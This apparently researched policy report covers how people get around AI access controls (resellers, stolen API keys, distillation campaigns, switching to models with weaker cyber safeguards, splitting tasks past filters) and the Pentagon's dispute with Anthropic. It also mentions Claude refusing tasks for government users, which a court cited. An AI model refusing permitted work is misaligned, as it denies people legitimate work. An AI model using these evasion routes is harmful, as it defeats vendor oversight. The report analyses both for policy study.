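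Resold Claude access can cost as little as 10% of the official price. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that explains part of the discount. Resellers exploit free trials, route requests through companies' unprotected customer-support bots, and sometimes pay with stolen cards. *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* (Tom's Hardware) adds that some resellers use stolen credentials, secretly serve a different model, or sell customers' prompts and answers as AI training data.

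Buyers of resold access may also be defrauded. According to Anthropic, one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different AI model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. These customers already had Anthropic accounts, so at least some of them presumably wanted a discount rather than a way round a ban. Sales of resold access therefore shouldn't all be counted as evasion.

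#### Stolen keys

Some of the supply comes from stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the vendor. Businesses accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and criminals search for them constantly. A thief can sell a key or use it at the owner's expense. The vendor sees the thief's activity under the owner's name, which makes monitoring harder. Associates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

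Requests sent through a stolen or resold account still reach the vendor's model, so trained refusals and safeguard classifiers still apply. CNAS notes that a transfer station can't hide the prompt itself. But the vendor can no longer tell one customer from another. A classifier that examines a single request can still work, but the data for a monitor that looks for patterns over several weeks may mix together hundreds of strangers' requests.

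#### The attempt on a pre-release model

The Russian-speaking hacker mentioned earlier tried to reach a pre-release Claude model that nobody was selling access to. According to Anthropic, the hacker had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. The hacker then turned to the AI industry and tricked one company's automated testing system into revealing its API keys for several vendors' models. Over about four days, the hacker tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies.

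None of this gave the hacker the unreleased model. But the hacker still used the stolen keys to carry out attacks with models the victims could already access, and the victims paid for that use.

The difference is probably due to how many people had access. A stolen key gives a thief only its owner's permissions, so when few customers can use a model, few keys give access to it. That protection isn't complete. In April 2026, according to ASIS International, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, even though only about 40 organisations had access.

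#### Attacks that don't need the best model

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the agency said attackers connect automated attack software either to cheap, efficient open models or to illegal resellers of API access. The software was originally designed for companies to test their own defences.

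These attacks are simple. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they exploit weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, and only their speed has changed. The rise in attacks also coincided with the release of free attack-testing tools, so a greater supply of resold access may not have caused it.

The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers use each source. If a cheap open model is good enough for this work, closing the resellers would move many of the attacks to other models rather than prevent them. It would matter more for work at the limit of what the newest models can do.

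### Copying the model

A reseller's customer needs the vendor's model for every answer, but a company that distils the model uses it to train one of its own. The company can train on the restricted model's answers, and can also have that model clean its training data or grade its own model's attempts at a task. The company's model is usually worse than the original, but the company can keep using it after the vendor closes every account.

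Anthropic says it found in its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, because better general reasoning improves performance on almost everything. If the company that made the copy then releases its weights, people who couldn't have copied the model themselves get a substitute without the original vendor's safeguards. This is the main reason copying matters more than the small number of participants would suggest. CNAS adds that other Chinese developers can also distil from the copy.

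#### The numbers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The figures in the September report are much larger. The table shows daily averages, calculated where Anthropic gave a time period.

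| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
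| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. They also count only what Anthropic detected, and better detection could explain some of the increase. Even so, DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Anthropic's bans and public accusations didn't end the campaigns.

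Alibaba responded especially quickly to a ban. It used two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000, and moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic closed the first. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate, an account that lasted a week would supply about 6,000 exchanges. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several developers were apparently using the same intermediaries.

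Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Over ten days, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

Some customers whom Anthropic would have refused therefore used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic thinks one was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That customer asked what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Another was working with data from a Russian defence agency through DeepSeek. Researchers who counted these people as users of Chinese models would have overestimated displacement.

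### How Z.ai gave up on Fable

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, met stronger safeguards on one model than on others during a distillation campaign. Over ten days in June 2026, it used 273 fraudulent accounts to try to copy Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. It also had Claude judge other models' answers and filter Z.ai's training data.

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.ai began a separate campaign to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models. Its researchers prepared hacking exercises for strong models to solve. They first tried Fable, but its stricter cyber safeguards made the results worse, and Z.ai eventually stopped trying to use it.

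Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another American company. Anthropic says they switched specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They got most of what they wanted from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to evaluate its answers.

This is unusually direct evidence about switching, because Anthropic reports why the users switched as well as what they did. The safeguards protected the abilities and model they covered, but Z.ai continued the project by switching to models from another vendor and older ones from Anthropic. GLM 5.3 later produced working attacks on Firefox. Nobody has shown how much of that ability came from the substitute models, or how much stronger GLM 5.3 would have been with Fable's answers.

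In September 2026, three US security agencies said that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. This may be compatible with Z.ai's failure, because the safeguards that stopped Z.ai covered cyber abilities, whereas the agencies say Moonshot wanted abilities such as coding, data analysis and computer vision. A safeguard against hacking help wouldn't necessarily block ordinary programming requests.

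Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Together with the failed attempt on the pre-release model, this suggests that offering a model to only a few customers has worked better than banning a country from a model that everyone else can buy. But it also means the vendor turns away nearly all its legitimate customers.

### How much copying contributes

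The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime, too, of training on exchanges with Claude bought from data sellers. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called similar claims by the White House "pure slander".

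American officials give differing accounts of how much distillation helps Chinese companies. The three security agencies call it the core of those companies' development strategy. But a White House memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), says that models built this way rest on "fragile foundations" and may prove unreliable. Both could be true if copying improves test scores more than performance on unfamiliar work.

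Independent researchers are more cautious. Erik Cambria, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry. Austin Horng-En Wang, of the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have published its February accusations partly to strengthen the case for keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. Anthropic does use distillation as an argument for chip controls, which is a reason to want outside confirmation, but that interest doesn't explain the traffic.

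CNAS tries to estimate how much material was extracted. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, puts the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the examples of good answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 model totaled 6.4 billion tokens. From these estimates, CNAS concludes that the extracted material would exceed R1's examples by orders of magnitude even if it were divided among the three developers.

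That is roughly right for MiniMax, whose share would be about 18 to 49 times the size of R1's examples. But it's wrong for DeepSeek, which made only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they would total 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than in R1's examples. Volume is also a poor measure of training value, since many exchanges may be repetitive or useless.

CNAS's other arguments are indirect. It says that well-funded companies in a competitive market wouldn't keep paying for distillation if it didn't work, and cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts. Epoch AI has also found that distillation meaningfully improved some publicly available models on particular tests. These are good reasons to think copying helps, but they don't show whether it accounts for a tenth of a Chinese model's recent progress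 or most of it.

CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, because technical skills may be easier to copy, but so could a decision to use scarce computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

### Two readings of evasion

#### The ban fails

This history could mean that country bans don't work. The congressional investigation found that Chinese users kept their access through intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls. Just Security argues that companies' technical defences have not been enough and that the US government should impose escalating legal penalties on those responsible. The largest known campaigns came after Anthropic extended its ban in 2025. Resellers treat closed accounts as a business expense.

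This reading is mostly right for determined AI developers, who have money, staff and a strong motive. None of the published bans kept them away from Claude's generally available models for long. But this evidence, like the misuse reports, leaves out people who gave up, such as a company that obeyed the 2025 rule and switched to a Chinese model, or a student who couldn't find a reseller they trusted.

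#### The ban imposes real costs

The opposite reading is that people take this trouble because the substitutes aren't as good. People in China can use Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi without breaking any vendor's regional rules, yet many buy Claude from strangers. ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens in China*, an essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a market that extends well beyond elite researchers to people who simply want better AI tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

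Moonshot makes Kimi, one of the best open-weight models, yet it sent its own customers to Claude. This seems to be even stronger evidence, but Moonshot may have been short of computing power or wanted Claude's answers for training. Neither reason would mean that Kimi's answers were too poor to sell.

Buyers' preference for Claude shows that the substitutes are worse for at least some work, but not that the ban hurts buyers much. Suppose Claude is worth 100 points to a programmer in China and the best domestic model is worth 80. The 20-point difference gives the programmer a reason to use a reseller. If the reseller supplies the real Claude, and the added risk and inconvenience take away 3 points, the programmer still gets 97 and loses only 3 because of the ban.

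If the reseller often serves a weaker model and sells the programmer's code, resold access might be worth only 75. The programmer would then do better with the domestic model, and the ban would leave them worse off by the full 20. So the second reading depends on both how good resold access is and how far the substitutes lag behind.

Large developers appear to gain much more than they lose, since they kept going and some expanded. This is less clear for ordinary users, because the discount hides risks that many of them may not know about. The ban may therefore do the most harm to people who pose little danger, while doing less to stop the companies Anthropic had most in mind.

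### Data that would decide between them

Test purchases would be the cheapest way to start. Researchers could buy access from a large sample of resellers and send each one questions that distinguish Claude from other models. That would show how often buyers get the model they paid for. Repeating the purchases for several months would show how often the service fails and whether prices rise after a vendor closes many accounts.

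Resellers' financial records would be even more useful. If the "ban cost" is 2% of their spending, vendors are barely affecting them, while 40% would mean that enforcement is a serious burden. Vendors could publish related figures on how long fraudulent accounts last before a ban and how much use each one gets, but they would need to use the same detection methods each time.

A survey of companies affected by the 2025 rule could ask which model they use now and what the change cost them. Some would lie about using resold Claude, but even anonymous answers would give researchers more information about the companies that complied than anything published so far.

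The contribution of distillation is harder to measure. The best experiment would train the same model twice, once with the copied material and once without it. CNAS says analysts have neither the original models nor the data, and that a full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments could still show which abilities copying improves most.

Z.ai's retreat could help test whether access to the best model matters, because Fable's safeguards blocked its cyber abilities much more than its ordinary coding. If access matters, GLM's hacking ability should fall further behind the leading models while its coding ability keeps pace. Evaluators would need to run the same private tests on GLM versions from before and after the retreat, and account for the other American model that Z.ai used instead.

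## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove two restrictions, and when Anthropic refused, it openly moved its work to other companies' models. Many users shut out by Anthropic's country ban instead hid their identity and kept using Claude. Court records and press reports make the Pentagon's switch the best-documented case of a customer changing AI vendors because of a restriction.

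| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon gives Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and makes similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Autumn 2025 | It asks Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 27 February | President Trump and Hegseth announce a ban on Anthropic; OpenAI announces a Pentagon deal within hours |
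| 2 March | OpenAI announces changes to its terms |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| May | The Pentagon reaches agreements with seven companies |
| 27 August | A court in California strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | A court in Washington upholds the other |
| October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |
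| 18 November | The government opposes Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

### The two restrictions

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes that Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, instead of the commercial version's filters. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

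The usage policy was looser too. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model picks a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches a strike by itself. The limit on autonomous warfare didn't rule out using Claude to suggest targets in the war with Iran, as long as people made the decisions.

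Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It had no way to know whether anyone was violating the prohibitions, so they worked only if the Pentagon chose to follow them.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he said that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

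Hegseth's January memo turned the demand into general policy by requiring "any lawful use" wording in every new Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, thinks this covers technical safeguards and refusals as well as contract terms. If so, Anthropic couldn't have satisfied the Pentagon by moving its two restrictions from the contract to a filter or the model's training.

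### The break

Hegseth already had at least one willing replacement. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but that its model, Grok, wasn't seen as a complete alternative to Claude.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

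Lin points out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security. The second threat suggests that Hegseth didn't expect Claude to be easy to replace, since a customer with an equally good substitute has little reason to compel a supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

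Negotiations continued at first. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", but they never reached an agreement.

### What switching cost the Pentagon

Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before the break. Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance. Other vendors' models also needed security approval, and staff had to rebuild the software they had designed around Claude. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes Michael: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop."

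Air Force Times published interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors soon after the designation. Joe Saunders, chief executive of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. One official said staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for some large-dataset searches that Claude used to do. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sort through data.

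Replacing Claude in Maven was probably the biggest job. Maven is an intelligence and targeting platform run by the software company Palantir, and it grew out of a project Google left in 2018. It contained many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of the platform. Some staff deliberately delayed switching. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline.

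The Pentagon's order of 5 March gave its departments 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said Maven had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said it still used Claude in late September. Both accounts could be partly true if new work went to other models while some older workflows still used Claude.

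In October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The switch therefore took between seven and eight months, longer than the Pentagon had ordered but much shorter than Saunders had estimated. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals, or Saunders may have been thinking of a harder kind of replacement.

The quality of the replacements is less clear. In March, one contractor said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had reason to present the change as a success. An official also told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the difference on features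 the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the models.

Most of these problems were temporary, and the next vendor that refuses the Pentagon will probably be easier to replace. Michael concluded that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute. The Pentagon now has several vendors with approved models, so switching takes less work and causes a smaller loss in quality. Anthropic's refusal may have encouraged these changes and so left other vendors with less power to insist on their own limits.

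#### The exception for Mythos

The government kept some ties with Anthropic. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using the model. In May, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was unusually good at finding and fixing software flaws.

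The Pentagon could replace Claude for analysis and coding, but Mythos had few substitutes. The government's interest in Mythos is hard to reconcile with the claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic to supply a safe model.

On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. He said it wasn't using Claude for war activities, its supply chain or the things Anthropic refused to do. That is narrower than October's statement and leaves room for other uses. A ban also doesn't guarantee that everybody complies. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, WIRED reported in October that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code account to an unclassified Pentagon system for about two months. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations had no merit, and it isn't clear whether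 the alleged use came before or after the ban.

#### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the court that the full set of sanctions could cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Estimating large losses helped Anthropic's legal case, but these effects on customers are plausible.

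Anthropic's value still rose from $380 billion in March, according to Bloomberg, to almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. The dispute can't explain most of that increase, though it did bring Anthropic some consumers. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's American store during a boycott of ChatGPT. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had so many other customers, but a smaller vendor that depends on government work might not be able to.

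### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two limits. It lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems (OpenAI, 2026). It also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The comparison below draws on Lin's ruling and what OpenAI has published.

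| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, apart from listed exceptions; offered to keep only two | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements, and safety and oversight protocols |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" |
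| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by existing law and Pentagon policy; no models on devices outside the cloud |
| Intelligence agencies | Some intelligence work allowed | The Pentagon's own intelligence agencies would need a new agreement |
| Interpretation | Reportedly wanted the power to enforce explicit limits | Mainly up to the government |
| Checking | Couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model | Runs its own filters, with security-cleared staff involved |

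#### The wording

OpenAI's surveillance clause is broader than Anthropic's in one way, because it isn't limited to mass surveillance. Deliberately using the model to monitor a single American could break OpenAI's rule without breaking Anthropic's. But two qualifications could make OpenAI's clause much weaker than it looks.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could emphasise that the law already restricts surveillance, or it could mean that the ban prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published wording supports the second reading. Under that reading, the government would decide which surveillance is prohibited, because its lawyers interpret the law first and are often the only ones to do so before the model is used. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that didn't depend on whether the Pentagon considered the surveillance lawful.

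The word "intentionally" raises a different problem. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and it produces profiles of 500 Americans who had called the suspect. The Pentagon could say that it intended to investigate the foreigner and that the profiles were incidental. Tillipman argues that the word could defeat the prohibition unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable results.

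OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which would stop the Pentagon from loosening the limits by changing its own policy. How well this works depends on parts of the agreement that OpenAI hasn't published.

#### Enforcement

Clear wording wouldn't have given either company a quick remedy. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that objects usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Anthropic's agreement was an "Other Transaction", which falls outside the main procurement rules and gives the parties only the remedies they negotiate. OpenAI hasn't said which kind it signed. Tillipman adds that the government might not let a company end its contract, and that ending it wouldn't undo a use that has already happened. According to the Washington Post, officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw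 it before a replacement was ready.

OpenAI's technical controls could do more. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, that OpenAI operates and can update the safety filters, and that it hasn't supplied a version without safety training. OpenAI can therefore stop a request as it happens, which Anthropic couldn't do. Keeping models off devices also rules out some autonomous weapons, such as a drone that has to run the model on board without a connection.

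But a connected weapon could still get instructions from the cloud. A filter would also have trouble recognising surveillance, because the same analysis of phone records could be lawful or forbidden depending on whose records they are. Earlier tests showed that users can easily hide a harmful task by splitting it up, and a filter probably has even less context in classified work.

The published terms also don't settle whether the filter or the permission gives way when a filter blocks something that "all lawful purposes" would allow. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon wouldn't accept the block for long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to recognise this when he spoke to staff in early March. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models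 would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Altman also predicted at least one rival, probably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". If he is right, OpenAI's safeguards will last only while its models are enough better than the rival's to be worth the inconvenience. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, and Maven's users were comparing Grok with ChatGPT by September. However, that standard still excludes unlawful uses, and xAI's terms aren't public.

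Some critics thought OpenAI's protections were mostly for show. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called them "window dressing", according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). Amodei called the technical layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. Gao was criticising his own employer, while Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI. Their objection applies most strongly to the wording of the protections. OpenAI's ability to see and block requests is a real advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, if OpenAI is willing to use it against an important customer.

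### Two rulings on the blacklisting

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, so the courts decided only whether it could also declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth had done so under two laws that define the term differently.

The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms did not pose such a risk. The government had originally suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it produced no evidence of this. It also conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also found that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment.

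The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product in a way that disrupts it or denies its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon. They held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. They also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

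The majority pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users, and that the parties had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. The refusals the government stressed in her court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The disagreement over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about it. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

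The appeals court warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the models and could supply updated versions.

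This reasoning weakens the case for treating value training and application-layer restrictions as separate. The dispute started over two contract terms, but the court relied heavily on what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. Under this ruling, a vendor that removed every contractual limit could still be a supply chain risk if its model sometimes refused lawful requests.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the ruling could also reach ordinary features, such as a vendor's ability to update its software or cut off customers who don't pay. OpenAI's safety filters seem to qualify even more clearly, because OpenAI can change them at any time and they can block a request during an operation. The Pentagon therefore has a legal basis for acting against the controls that make OpenAI's agreement more enforceable than Anthropic's. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented,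 warned that the government could use the ruling against any contractor that enforces lawful terms the government dislikes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which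 the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Pentagon won't have to buy Claude again even if Anthropic wins.

### Who should set military limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress to decide how the armed forces operate, and a software supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them. A senior official told Bloomberg that the military won't let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

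Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander under attack might not have time for that. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin underestimated this uncertainty. He accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of something essential can't also keep control over lawful military uses.

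This is a good reason not to depend on Anthropic, but a much weaker reason to stop defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth's first announcement did. Michael has also described the dispute as broader than it was. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, but the court record shows that Anthropic had offered to drop all but two of its restrictions.

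Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei defends the restriction on autonomous weapons by arguing that a manufacturer should be able to say when its product isn't reliable enough for a particular job. He argues that the danger of AI surveillance is partly that it would work too well, and would let the government do things lawmakers never imagined when they wrote the rules. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. This makes it hard to see the restrictions as a veto, although the Pentagon couldn't have switched quickly while Claude was the only model on its classified systems.

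NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. People often cite this to argue that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary, but it also makes the Pentagon's refusal harder to explain, since agreeing would have required it to give up little. The Pentagon's answer is that accepting even a harmless restriction would concede the principle that vendors can set limits. Anthropic wanted the limits in writing because intentions can change.

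Tillipman thinks neither side's preferred contract would be adequate. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and companies negotiate them without public debate. She agrees with the Pentagon that a vendor shouldn't set public policy, but doesn't think the executive should set it through private deals either. She wants Congress and the courts to decide on surveillance, targeting and intelligence oversight, which is close to Schneier and Sanders's view.

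The difficulty is what to do until Congress acts. Members have introduced bills on the subject, but the administration has proposed extending "any lawful" terms to civilian agencies. In February, the only limits available beyond existing law were contractual. A vendor can therefore accept Tillipman's argument and still insist on a restriction for now, as long as it doesn't present its contract as a replacement for legislation.

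Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, considered Anthropic's resistance naive because he thought a government won't let a private company keep the final say over a technology this important to national power. The severity of the government's response supports his view. If Anthropic expected to keep both the contract and the restrictions, it misjudged Hegseth. But even if the retaliation was predictable, that doesn't mean it was justified or that refusing was pointless. Anthropic kept most of its business through the dispute and persuaded one court that the retaliation was illegal.

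### What the refusal changed

There is no public evidence that the restrictions prevented any prohibited use. The Pentagon said it planned none, and Anthropic had no way to detect one. The Pentagon may never have attempted a prohibited use, in which case there was nothing for the restrictions to stop or for other vendors to take over.

The refusal probably didn't delay such uses by much, either. Replacing Claude everywhere took more than seven months, but most of the lost productivity affected work that Anthropic allowed, such as searching data and writing code. Someone who wanted to try a use that Anthropic prohibited would have needed only one other approved model. xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms before the break, so any delay lasted only until Grok was ready for the relevant system and good enough for the task.

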